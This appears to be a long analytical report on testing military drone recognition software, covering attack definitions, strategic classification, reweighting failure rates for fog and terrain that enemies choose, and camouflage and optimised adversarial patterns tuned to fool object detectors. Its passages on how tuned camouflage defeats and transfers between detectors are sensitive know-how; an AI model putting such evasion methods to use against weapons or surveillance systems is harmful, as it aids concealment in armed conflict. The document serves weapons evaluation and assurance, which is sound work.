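Gilmer and colleagues propose describing attackers by what they are free to change. One of their categories suits military vehicles well: the attacker may present any input that still delivers its payload, as malware must still run. A transport crew can paint, net or cage a truck however it likes as long as the truck still drives and carries its load. The result doesn't have to look inconspicuous to people, so a set of attacks written under this rule could have included white stripes. The rule helps an attack team decide what to search, but not which cases belong to that team. For that, Gilmer and colleagues rely on intent, defining an adversarial example as an input that an attacker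 designed to cause a mistake.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines attacks by both intent and form. It excludes failures outside "the context of adversarial use", defines an integrity attack as "deliberate interference" that makes a model perform badly, and describes evasion as modifying the inputs to a deployed model. As under the Pentagon's definition of evasion, stripes meant to fool drones count, but armour meant to stop warheads doesn't. Civilian habits don't count either. Nor does waiting for fog, because it modifies no inputs and none of the taxonomy's six attacker capabilities covers choosing when to appear. The taxonomy is a sensible catalogue for an attack team, but using it to separate attacks from natural variation would leave the enemy who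 waits for fog to the random trials, which assume that no enemy chooses when to appear.

### What the optimisation test gets right

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, from everything to almost nothing. One obvious option is to draw the line somewhere on that scale, separating tuned attacks from everything else. All three hard cases would then count as natural changes, and so would the zebra trucks, as far as anyone knows.

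Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure for producing inputs that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a distribution, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample. The netting's designers finished their work before the recogniser existed, so their pattern can't depend on it. Testers can therefore hang nets on trucks, photograph them in many places and measure how often the recogniser misses a netted truck. The result will remain useful as long as the nets and the way crews hang them stay the same.

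However, this measures only the failure rate on netted trucks, not how many trucks will have nets. That number can depend on the model even though the pattern doesn't, because crews will hang more nets if they lose fewer netted trucks.

Tuning is also hard to separate from guessing. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and showed them to a recogniser hardened against small changes. They used no information about the model's parameters, and the median number of tries before it made an error was six. A transport unit can't test a model this cleanly, because a truck that returns may have been overlooked or merely lucky. But a unit that watches hundreds of trucks and keeps doing whatever seems to work is tuning against the model, though slowly and without knowing it.

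### Games against nature and games against an opponent

The response test uses a distinction from game theory. In a game against nature, a player faces uncertainty but no opponent with a stake in the result. Planting wheat, for example, does not make hail more likely. In a game against an opponent, the opponent's choice may depend on the player's. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, describe the battlefield as "an intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world".

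The truck recogniser's overall failure rate is qf + (1 − q)g, where q is the condition share of netted trucks, f is the failure rate on them and g is the failure rate on all other trucks. In a game against nature, q doesn't depend on f, and testers can estimate q by counting trucks. Against an opponent, q may rise when f rises. An evaluator applies the response test by asking whether q would rise if f did.

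Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies people who change their features in response to a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game between two players. Jury goes first and publishes a classifier that answers +1 for "accepted" or −1 for "rejected". Contestant sees the classifier, may change the input at a cost, and receives a payoff equal to the classifier's answer minus that cost. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises the answer by 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that the classifier's answer on the changed input matches the correct answer for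 the original input.

In a simple case, Jury can allow for the gaming. Suppose the school wants families who started with more than 50 books, and 50 extra books cost exactly 2. It should set the requirement at 100. Families who started with more than 50 can make up the difference for less than 2, while the rest would have to spend 2 or more and won't find it worthwhile. This works because Jury knows what a change costs. The example also suggests that a truck recogniser should rely on features that are hard to alter. Crews can easily repaint a truck, but they can't easily shorten it or run it without a hot engine.

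With more complicated costs, Jury may have no practical way to find the best classifier. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating it is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method fast enough for all large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) has a similar result for the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. A programme therefore can't count on computing the ideal recogniser for an enemy who responds. The response test requires only a judgement of whether the enemy would respond and roughly how much.

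The model also handles civilians better than the attack taxonomies do. If +1 means "leave this vehicle alone", soldiers and civilians both want that label and may change their habits to get it. When a soldier gets it, the classifier is wrong and Jury's score falls, but when a civilian gets it, the classifier is right and both sides gain. Hardt and colleagues reject games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss for a similar reason, since a college also benefits when it admits a good student.

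Unlike Contestant, real truck crews have not seen the classifier. But Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy protects a classifier for long, because outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions, and crews can see which trucks are hit. An evaluator will not know the enemy's exact costs either. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, allowing for errors in their estimates of spammers' costs and of how much gaming would occur. Their method still beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming. Spammers aren't soldiers, but the result suggests that rough cost estimates can be useful.

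### Whether an enemy's choice can have a probability

An evaluator might accept that q can change and still want to assign probabilities to its possible values. A 2008 dispute over bioterrorism concerned whether analysts should do this for an intelligent opponent. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using a method from nuclear safety called probabilistic risk analysis. Analysts divide an event into steps, give each possible outcome of each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities along every path. The DHS model had 17 steps, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices of target and agent as they would for a valve failure.

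In *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a committee of the US National Research Council objected to assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the terrorists in the model would be no more likely to choose it. Fixed probabilities also didn't suit opponents who can observe American defences and react to them. The committee argued that the analysis should produce the probabilities of an adversary's choices, rather than take them from experts at the start. It recommended modelling terrorists as people who watch the defences and try to achieve as much as they can against them. In its view, this would give a conservative estimate of the risk without requiring anyone to predict what terrorists would really do.

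Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defended probabilistic risk analysis in a note that DHS commissioned in response to the committee's draft. They argued that every probability depends on what people know at the time, and that analysts can estimate attack probabilities for the present defences and re-estimate them when the defences change. They conceded that absolute probabilities of attack are hard to judge, but thought it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely. DHS also polled seven risk experts. Five agreed that the method is useful for analysing terrorism, and two had reservations about using it alone.

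The poll is a weak answer to the committee, because the experts gave opinions on the method in general and were not necessarily familiar with the DHS model. The argument about estimating again is stronger. Both sides accept that the probabilities change with the defences, and they differ mainly on whether to work out the change beforehand. For a truck recogniser, waiting and recounting is reasonable if testers can keep up with the enemy. They might keep up with a new type of vehicle that takes years to build, but probably not with new paint, so for paint it makes more sense to work out the enemy's response in advance.

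Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation with the same difficulty. It compares an ordinary image recogniser with one hardened against a particular attack. The hardened one makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking, but it is the better choice if such attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold is a good guide only if the defender's choice of recogniser doesn't affect how often attackers are present. The choice may well affect this, since attackers have more to gain against the ordinary one.

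Analysts who want to model the attacker's decisions still see an important role for probabilities in assessing an adversary's capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks, according to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*. In the truck example, the failure rate on netted trucks is a vulnerability that random trials can measure. But the enemy decides what share of trucks to net, so counting last year's trucks won't show what that share will be once the weapon is in use.

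### Applying the response test without reading minds

The response test is the most practical of the four because an evaluator can replace most questions about motive with questions about cost. In the netting example, suppose a loaded truck is worth $100,000 and drones destroy 2% of trucks on each trip. If nets confuse the recogniser enough to halve those losses, each net saves an average of $1,000 a trip. A $200 net pays for itself on the first trip, so netting will probably spread unless nets are scarce or catch in the wheels. Where crews already net every parked truck, the share with nets can't rise, and testers should simply photograph parked trucks with their nets on.

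This reasoning assumes only that enemy crews want to avoid losing their trucks and can tell roughly what helps. The evaluator doesn't have to know whether the crews have heard of image recognition.

The response test, as worded, could misclassify cages. Crews fit them because drones carry warheads, so the share of caged vehicles might rise just as quickly if the recogniser had no trouble with them. Read literally, the test would then count cages as natural variation, and testers would use an outdated share. The evaluator should therefore also ask whether the share would change because the weapon is in use, whatever its weaknesses. For cages, it very likely would. If the recogniser does have trouble with them, more caged vehicles will survive and more crews will copy them, even if everyone believes the steel is what protected the vehicles.

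When civilians change their behaviour, the evaluator has to consider whether the change makes mistaken strikes more or less likely. If drones keep striking white vans by mistake, people will drive fewer white vans, which should reduce the number of mistaken strikes. But people may also guess wrongly about what makes them safe. Drivers who start to travel at night or in groups could look more like a military convoy. Civilians are not trying to make the recogniser fail, so the most damaging way they could behave is a poor guide to what they will do. Traffic counts from before the weapon arrived are also a poor guide, because people may have changed how they travel since. And if an enemy wants the weapon to hit civilians, as Senator Gallego feared, it may try to get them to behave in ways that the recogniser mistakes for military activity.

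Once the weapon is in service, the evaluator can compare the prediction with what happens. If stripes spread on roads within the drones' range but not on similar roads beyond it, that is fair evidence that crews are responding to the drones. It is weaker evidence that the stripes work, because crews may adopt a useless measure if they believe in it. They may also overlook a real weakness for years. A "yes" on the response test therefore means that a competent enemy could be expected to exploit the weakness, but this particular enemy may not.

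If the test is applied strictly, very little may count as natural. An army can wait for fog or frost, and by choosing when, where and how to move, it can slightly shift the share of almost any condition. The evaluator therefore has to judge how far and how quickly the army could shift that share. Its options are often limited in practice, because troops at the front need fuel and ammunition whatever the weather.

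The response test also can't be applied to a condition that nobody has thought of. An evaluator who had thought of white stripes in April 2026, a month before the photographs appeared, could have classified them as an enemy's choice, because paint is cheap and crews can see which trucks come back.

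## Weather and terrain: recalculating a failure rate when the enemy picks the conditions

An enemy can raise the share of its encounters that take place in fog just by waiting for it. If a weapon does badly in fog, the testers have to recalculate its failure rate for the mix of conditions the enemy would choose.

### Attacks timed for fog

In early November 2025, Russian troops in light vehicles pushed into the southern suburbs of Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian corps defending the city said the Russians were using bad weather, including thick fog, which limited its aerial reconnaissance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk* (2025). The fog made both drone surveillance and drone strikes less effective, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Under heavy fog, Russia presses into Pokrovsk*. Near Hulyaipole, on another part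 of the front, small Russian groups advanced on foot or by motorcycle when the weather kept Ukrainian drones from flying, according to military sources cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025).

A senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate Pokrovsk in rain or fog, compared with at most 10 in fair weather, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025). The Institute didn't think the weather was decisive and gave more weight to months of Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply routes. Weather still matters for testing, though, because Russian commanders like to move when drones can't see well.

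They did so again a year later, on 13 November 2026, when fog settled over part of the Donetsk region at four in the morning and stayed for nine hours. Russian forces attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk with armoured vehicles and infantry while the fog halved Ukrainian drone sorties, according to Axe (2026), in *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*. The Ukrainians still spotted one armoured column miles from the front. The drone forces' daily count of Russian troops hit fell from 688 the day before to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

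None of these numbers measures recognition software, because human pilots fly many of the drones and a grounded drone makes no recognition errors. Suppose a drone would fly over every truck in clear weather, fog halves the flights, and the software misses 15% of the trucks that a drone does fly over. The drones would then find 42.5% of the trucks in fog. A failure rate per encounter leaves out the trucks that no drone flew over, so the assurance argument needs a separate figure for lost flights.

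### What weather and terrain do to recognisers

The most quoted figures for military recognition software in bad weather are from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in imagery, managed about 60%, and 30% in snow. York (2024), in *NYT*, repeats these figures without saying how many pictures they came from. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, says that nobody had adapted the software to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. She says the team then gathered more satellite pictures and had the algorithms retrained overnight. The 30% figure is therefore best read as a measure of past performance, and it may be due as much to a lack of snowy training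 pictures as to the snow.

Terrain can matter as much as weather. The success rate of Maven models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the software's tracking of a ship. An enemy can often choose woods over open fields, or a rough sea over a calm one, even though it doesn't usually choose which country to fight in based on how well the recogniser works there.

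Newer measurements come mostly from civilian research. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day road pictures, then tested them on real pictures of fog, snow, rain and night. The standard score they used, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Depending on the detector, the score fell by 0–3% in fog, 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night. The clear pictures came from a different collection than the others, so differences in streets and cameras may explain part of the loss.

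Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) found that fog can ruin drone detection, although the figures above suggest that an enemy should wait for nightfall and ignore fog. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, they added ten levels of artificial fog to video of small drones filmed from the ground. A detector trained on clear video scored 0.956 without fog and 0.048 in the thickest fog. The share of drones it found had already dropped from 92% to 38% at the third-lightest level.

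Fog lowered the same score by at most 3% in one experiment and by 95% in the other. Distance is one likely reason. A car just ahead in traffic stays visible in fog that would hide it from a Hornet several hundred metres away. A small drone also has little contrast with the sky, even without fog. The artificial fog was densest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread it evenly, it lowered the score less, though still by a great deal.

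A thermal camera changes which conditions are worst. It works in the dark, but has trouble at thermal crossover, when a target and its background are about equally warm, as often happens around dawn and dusk. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) found that even the best detector it tested missed over 40% of drones in thermal video, and a larger share at thermal crossover. Trucks are larger and hotter than small drones, so the 40% doesn't apply to them, but an enemy could still make them harder to detect by waiting for thermal crossover.

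### Reweighting the failure rate

The previous section gave the overall failure rate for two conditions, netted trucks and all others. The formula for any number of conditions is

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

where each p is a condition share, each f is the failure rate under that condition, and the shares add up to 1. Every encounter has to fall under exactly one condition. In this example, all the figures are invented, including the one for netting:

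| Condition | Condition share | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Haze | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Fog | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Netting | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 3.3% |

Testers who sampled these encounters at random would report a failure rate of about 3.3%. If the enemy moves only in fog, the rate is 15%. If it puts nets over every vehicle, the rate is 40%. The recogniser and its four failure rates, one for each condition, are the same in all three cases. The testers can calculate the new totals without flying more trials, as long as they recorded the condition of each trial and the failure rates within each condition still hold.

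### Limiting how far the enemy can shift the mix

An army that has to deliver fuel every day can't move only in fog, and it may not have enough nets for every truck. A failure rate of 3.3% is then too low, and 40% is too high. For a figure in between, the evaluator can assume that the enemy can multiply the share of any condition by at most k, then find the mix of conditions that gives the highest failure rate within that limit.

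With k = 5, netting can rise from 2% to 10% of encounters, fog from 8% to 40%, and haze from 20% to 100%. The enemy uses the worst conditions first, so 10% of encounters have netting, 40% have fog, and the remaining 50% have haze. The failure rate is 0.10 × 40% + 0.40 × 15% + 0.50 × 3% = 11.5%.

This is also the average failure rate over the worst fifth of natural conditions. An enemy that can make any encounter five times as common can confine all its movements to one fifth of those conditions, so it picks the worst fifth: the 2% with netting, the 8% with fog and half of the 20% with haze. With a factor of k, it picks the worst 1/k. Financial analysts use the same kind of average for an investor's worst days and call it conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall.

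| Largest multiplier (k) | Most damaging mix | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The natural mix | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4% netting, 16% fog, 40% haze, 40% clear | 5.6% |
| 5 | 10% netting, 40% fog, 50% haze | 11.5% |
| 10 | 20% netting, 80% fog | 20% |
| 50 or more | All netting | 40% |

A multiplier of 1 gives the random-sample claim. An unlimited multiplier gives the failure rate in the worst tested condition. This is the closest the method gets to a worst-case claim, but 40% is still an average over netted trucks, and someone who searched for the most deceptive way to hang a net might find one that causes a failure every time. The method also doesn't cover untested conditions, because they have no failure rate to put into the formula.

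Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing a design by its performance in the worst mix within a limit. Engineers define a set of distributions, here every mix in which no share exceeds k times its natural value. For each possible design, they find the highest average failure rate for any mix in the set, then pick the design for which this figure is lowest. They can also train the recogniser this way, adjusting its parameters to lower the failure rate in the worst mix instead of the natural one.

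The choice of k can change which recogniser is better. Suppose a second recogniser (also invented) fails 2% of the time in clear weather, 4% in haze, 10% in fog and 30% with netting. In the natural mix it fails slightly more often than the first, at 3.6% against 3.3%. With k = 5 it fails less often, at 9% against 11.5%. The two rates are equal when k is about 1.4, so the second recogniser is the better choice even against an enemy with modest control over the mix.

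Real detectors involve the same kind of trade-off. When Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second detector on an equal mix of clear and foggy video, it did 9% worse than the first in clear conditions on a stricter version of their score (0.515 against 0.567). At the fifth of the ten fog levels, it scored 0.408 against the first detector's 0.088. In the thickest fog it scored only 0.093, so the extra training helped in moderate fog but didn't prevent failure in the worst. Engineers who assume a far more capable enemy than the real one may give up too much accuracy in clear weather, when much of the traffic may still move.

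### How many trials each condition needs

As with the striped trucks, random trials provide very little information about a rare condition that an enemy could make common. In the invented example, 1,000 random trials would include about 700 in clear weather, 200 in haze, 80 in fog and only 20 with netting. If the recogniser fails in 8 of the 20 trials with netting, the estimated failure rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 64%. For fog, 12 failures in 80 trials give an interval of roughly 8% to 25%.

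This happens in published work too. Mahin and colleagues used 487 night images that contained only 22 trucks, and three of their five detectors each found 5 of those trucks (23%). Even if the 22 trucks were independent trials, the 95% interval for the share missed would run from about 55% to 92%. They are probably right that detectors do badly on trucks at night, but a programme that used their 77% miss rate in the formula would be relying on only 22 trucks.

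Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in each condition beforehand. With 250 trials in each of the four conditions, a 40% failure rate under netting has an interval of roughly 34% to 46%, and a 15% rate in fog has an interval of about 11% to 20%. The standard error of the 11.5% estimate, which measures how far off it is likely to be by chance, falls from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points. Testers would need about 3,400 random trials to get a standard error that small.

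In this example, the testers can move 450 trials out of clear weather without getting a worse estimate of the natural failure rate. The standard error of the 3.3% is 0.53 points with equal samples from each condition and 0.56 with random ones, because clear weather produces few failures and 250 trials are enough to establish that. But the testers have to weight the results by the condition shares. If they counted failures in all 1,000 trials without weighting, they would report nearly 15%, the rate for an equal mix of conditions that no one expects.

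Recalculating the failure rate is easier than getting the trials it requires. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) point out in *Beyond Clear Skies* that bad weather is hard to control, reproduce or sample systematically. They compared eleven collections of real drone pictures and identified fog in none of them. Testers who do find fog may be tempted to fly all 250 trials on one morning, but this would give them only one sample of the weather, and they would learn little about how the recogniser performs in other fog.

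To get around the shortage, Lenhard and colleagues rendered 55,187 artificial images in which the same drone flies the same path past the same buildings in sun, rain, snow and fog. Any difference in the results must then come from the weather or the season, a degree of control that is almost impossible outdoors. This makes the method a good way to choose which conditions to test in real trials. To use the failure rates themselves, an assurance argument would need evidence, including some from real fog, that rendered fog affects the recogniser in the same way as real fog.

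### Where the multiplier comes from

The invented example took k = 5 for granted. In practice, somebody has to defend the number, and the evidence for it is thin.

If 8% of encounters happen in fog, the multiplier for fog can't exceed 12.5, because at that point every encounter happens in fog. The enemy may also get less fog than it wants, since it can wait for fog but can't make it appear, except locally with smoke. *Russian troops love fog* (Axe, 2026) reports that there was far less fog in the autumn of 2026 than Russian troops would have liked.

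The limit also depends on the enemy's task. A commander planning one attack can wait two weeks for the right morning, so the multiplier for that attack could well be 12.5. A supply unit has less choice about when to move, so its multiplier over a month might be 2 or 3. An enemy who prefers woods doesn't have to wait for them, but trucks need roads, and many roads run through open country. An evaluator can set a separate limit for each condition and fill the worst conditions first, as before.

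The Pokrovsk officer's estimate offers a rough starting point. Suppose an enemy moves four times as much per hour in fog as in other weather, and fog is present 8% of the time. Fog's share of all movement is then 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.92), or about 26%, which is 3.2 times its share of the time. The multiplier is less than 4 because the extra movement in fog also adds to the total. But the officer was estimating how many infantry, not trucks, could get through in one go. That number depends on both how often Russian commanders try and how often the drones stop them, and only the first belongs in the multiplier.

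Once the weapon is in service, the evaluator can compare records of enemy movement with records of the weather. This comparison will tend to understate the multiplier, because drones see less in fog. If 32% of movements happen in fog but only half as many drones are flying then, only 19% of recorded movements will be in fog. The evaluator would then calculate a multiplier of 2.4 instead of the true 4. Radar or ground sensors that work in fog would give a more accurate count.

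With this much uncertainty, it makes more sense to report the failure rate for several multipliers than to argue over one. The official approving the weapon can then see how much control over conditions the enemy would need to make the failure rate unacceptable. If the limit is 10%, the first recogniser in the example passes until k reaches about 4. The official may find it easier to judge whether the enemy could quadruple its use of fog and netting than whether 4 is the right value for k.

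The failure rates need updating too. Axe also credits Ukraine with better drones in 2026. A new camera or retrained software can change every f in the formula, so this winter's calculation shouldn't use results from last winter's recogniser.

### When the enemy picks the worst fog

The formula is valid only if the failure rate within each condition stays the same when that condition's share of encounters changes. This may not be true if the enemy can choose among kinds of fog. Suppose that the 8% of encounters in fog consists of 6% in light fog, where the recogniser fails 5% of the time, and 2% in dense fog, where it fails 45% of the time. The average failure rate in fog is still 15%, but it rises to 45% if the enemy waits for dense fog.

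Whether this affects the bounded figure depends on what the limit applies to. If the enemy can multiply each kind of fog by at most 5, the result is still 11.5%, because the enemy was already using as much light and dense fog as it could. If the limit applies only to fog in general, the enemy can raise the total to 40% and take all of it as dense fog. The failure rate is then 23.5%, about twice as high. Testers should therefore divide conditions as finely as the enemy can tell them apart, and report light and dense fog separately because a commander can see the difference.

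The measured results suggest that the dividing lines matter a good deal. In the experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues, more than 90% of the total loss had occurred by the sixth of the ten levels. Testing only in clear weather and in the thickest fog would not have shown where the detector stops being useful, and testing in whatever fog happened to occur could have given almost any result.

The failure rate has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how the testers categorize encounters. If no kind of encounter, however narrowly defined, can become more than k times as common as it is naturally, the failure rate can't exceed k times the natural rate. With k = 5 and a natural rate of 3.3%, the limit is 16.5%. An enemy would reach this limit if it somehow knew which encounters would fail and made all of them five times as common.

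The ceiling lets testers reuse a plain random-sample claim. The 299 clean trials that support "under 1%" also support "under 5%" against an enemy with a multiplier of 5. To support "under 1%" against that enemy, the testers would have to show a natural rate under 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean trials. That is five times as many, but they don't have to guess which conditions the enemy will prefer. The method only works for things that already occur in the natural mix. It doesn't cover white stripes, for example, because their share was roughly zero in April 2026 and multiplying it by 5 leaves it roughly zero.

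Combinations of conditions are harder to test. A crew can hang a net and then wait for fog, and the recogniser may do worse on a netted truck in fog than testers would predict from the separate results. If nets and fog occur independently, at 2% and 8%, about 1.6 encounters in 1,000 have both. Random trials will rarely include one, yet the enemy could make the combination routine on foggy mornings. Testers can treat the combination as its own condition, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and trucks with and without nets make 24 conditions, or 6,000 trials at 250 each. Most programmes would have to test only the combinations that a competent enemy would find useful and easy to arrange.

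### Many drones in the same fog

A failure rate is an average, and a commander may care more about how many drones fail at once. Suppose 20 drones each fly over one truck. On average, 0.66 of them fail in the example's natural mix of conditions, and 3 fail if the enemy moves in fog.

The chance of many failures at once grows much faster than the average number of failures. If each drone meets its own random condition, the chance that 5 or more of the 20 fail is about 1 in 2,500. In fog it is about 1 in 6. The fog estimate assumes that the drones fail independently of one another, so it is probably too low, because all 20 run the same software and look through the same air. If half of all fogs cause a 5% failure rate and the other half 25%, the average is still 3 failures, but the chance of 5 or more rises to nearly 3 in 10.

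If an enemy ignores the weather, most foggy mornings are quiet, and the trucks that drones miss in fog are a small part of the month's traffic. An enemy that waits for fog moves the most vehicles when the drones do worst, so they miss a larger share. In both cases, sending more drones of the same type to the same area helps less than the average failure rate would suggest, because fog thick enough to make one drone miss a truck may make them all miss it.

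A failure rate of "3.3% of encounters", estimated from a random sample, can therefore be accurate over a whole year and still mislead someone who relies on the drones to stop a particular attack. The assurance argument should also include the number of failures to expect when every drone meets the same bad condition, and the chance that failures exceed the number the defence can tolerate. Testers can estimate both from separate trials in each condition, provided they test in many different fogs and record which trials took place in the same one.

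## Camouflage and decoys: what tests measure and what they leave out

The 40% failure rate for netted trucks in the previous section was invented. Real figures for camouflaged military vehicles are scarce, and the most useful come from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, an experiment by researchers at Radboud University and TNO, a Dutch research institute.

### What branches and nets do to a recogniser

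The researchers trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, using 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage. For the test, they could find photographs of real camouflaged vehicles for only seven of the types, 303 in all. They compared the detector's scores on these with its scores on 190 photographs of the same seven types without camouflage. The scores use a strict version of mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 100, which also penalizes inaccurately drawn boxes around the vehicles.

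The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Foliage lowered it the most, followed by netting. Multi-spectral covers, designed to hide a vehicle from other sensors as well as from the eye, lowered it the least. The researchers think this is because branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral covers change its surface but leave its shape visible. A thermal camera might well have produced a different order.

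A good deal of the 29.8-point drop probably comes from the detector mistaking one armoured vehicle for another, so it doesn't mean that the detector overlooked 30% of the vehicles. Most of the photographs are close-ups with the vehicle in plain view, and the hard part is naming it, because six of the seven types have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. Confusing two types matters little if the drone may attack any of them, but a great deal if one is a Russian T-90 and the other a Ukrainian Leopard 2. Nobody can put 56.8 into the previous section's formula, which needs the share of vehicles that the detector missed or misnamed at the threshold the weapon will use.

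The researchers then tried to restore the detector's performance without collecting more photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They used image-editing models to add camouflage to the training pictures, and got the best results when these edited pictures made up a quarter of the training data. For comparison, they drew black bars across the pictures instead.

| Cover | Test photographs | Score after training on plain vehicles | With the better editing model's camouflage | With black bars |
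|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 | 58.6 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 | 68.5 |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 71.2 |

Training on the edited pictures recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points without lowering the score on plain vehicles. Training with black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, recovered 5.8 points, so part of the benefit comes from practice with partly hidden vehicles.

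Multi-spectral covers were the exception. The editing model hadn't learned what they look like, and its pictures seem to have made the detector slightly worse at finding them, although the difference could be due to variation between training runs. After the researchers gave the editing model 14 examples and raised the share of edited pictures to half, the score for these covers rose to 79.8. But the score for foliage was then only 62.9, compared with 74.2 for the best mix, so an enemy that can choose its cover would go back to using branches.

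The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one detector and that the test set is small. Foliage, for example, has about 13 photographs per vehicle type. The test is probably also too easy, because someone can take a close-up of a camouflaged tank only after finding it, and photographs of well-hidden tanks seldom end up in public collections. Detecting tanks from a drone several hundred metres up is harder, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harder.

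The researchers treat camouflage as a domain shift, although they note that people apply it intentionally. This makes sense for choosing training pictures, because extra pictures of branches help no matter why the branches are there. But the retrained detector scored 69.9 against covers that soldiers had chosen before it existed, so nobody in the experiment could respond to it.

### Patterns tuned to a detector

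Soldiers used branches and nets as camouflage long before image recognition existed. Some researchers now optimise camouflage patterns against a particular detector, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* has the clearest measurement of how much the optimisation adds. It uses computer-generated people in angular camouflage and compares random and optimised layouts of the same colours. With one set of dark colours, the average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the random layouts and 0.26 for the optimised ones. With the four other colour sets, the optimised layouts lowered it by between 0.32 and 0.36.

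The random layouts in each colour set gave similar scores, so testers who sampled ordinary camouflage of this style would have had little warning of what an optimised layout could do. The pattern also worked against other detectors in the same family as the one it was tuned to, with an average drop of about 0.37, so an enemy might not need a copy of the weapon's software. But the effect largely disappeared when the researchers recoloured the optimised layouts in a different set of colours. A crew that copied the design with whatever paint it had could easily end up with ordinary camouflage.

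A detector's test results also depend on which attack is used. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, tested their own optimised clothing and four earlier designs on the same detector, again in computer images. The earlier designs hid the wearer 3%, 4%, 12% and 43% of the time, while the new one did so 93% of the time. Researchers have some interest in making rival methods look weak, but the gap here is very large. A team that tested only the first three designs would have concluded that the detector was fairly safe. Against seven other detectors, the new clothing's success rate ranged from 40% to 96%, so a result for one detector is a poor guide to another.

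All of these results are digital, and patterns tend to work less well on real objects. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) attributes this to factors including manufacturing, light and distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches and found that the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. Paint that covers a whole truck should stay visible from much further away than a printed patch, so these distances don't carry over directly, but the result still suggests testing at the range from which the drone will search.

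Some of the effect persists in physical tests. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), optimised camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the kind of detector. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. They report that it still worked, but they counted success frame by frame in video of one person, so the frames are not independent trials.

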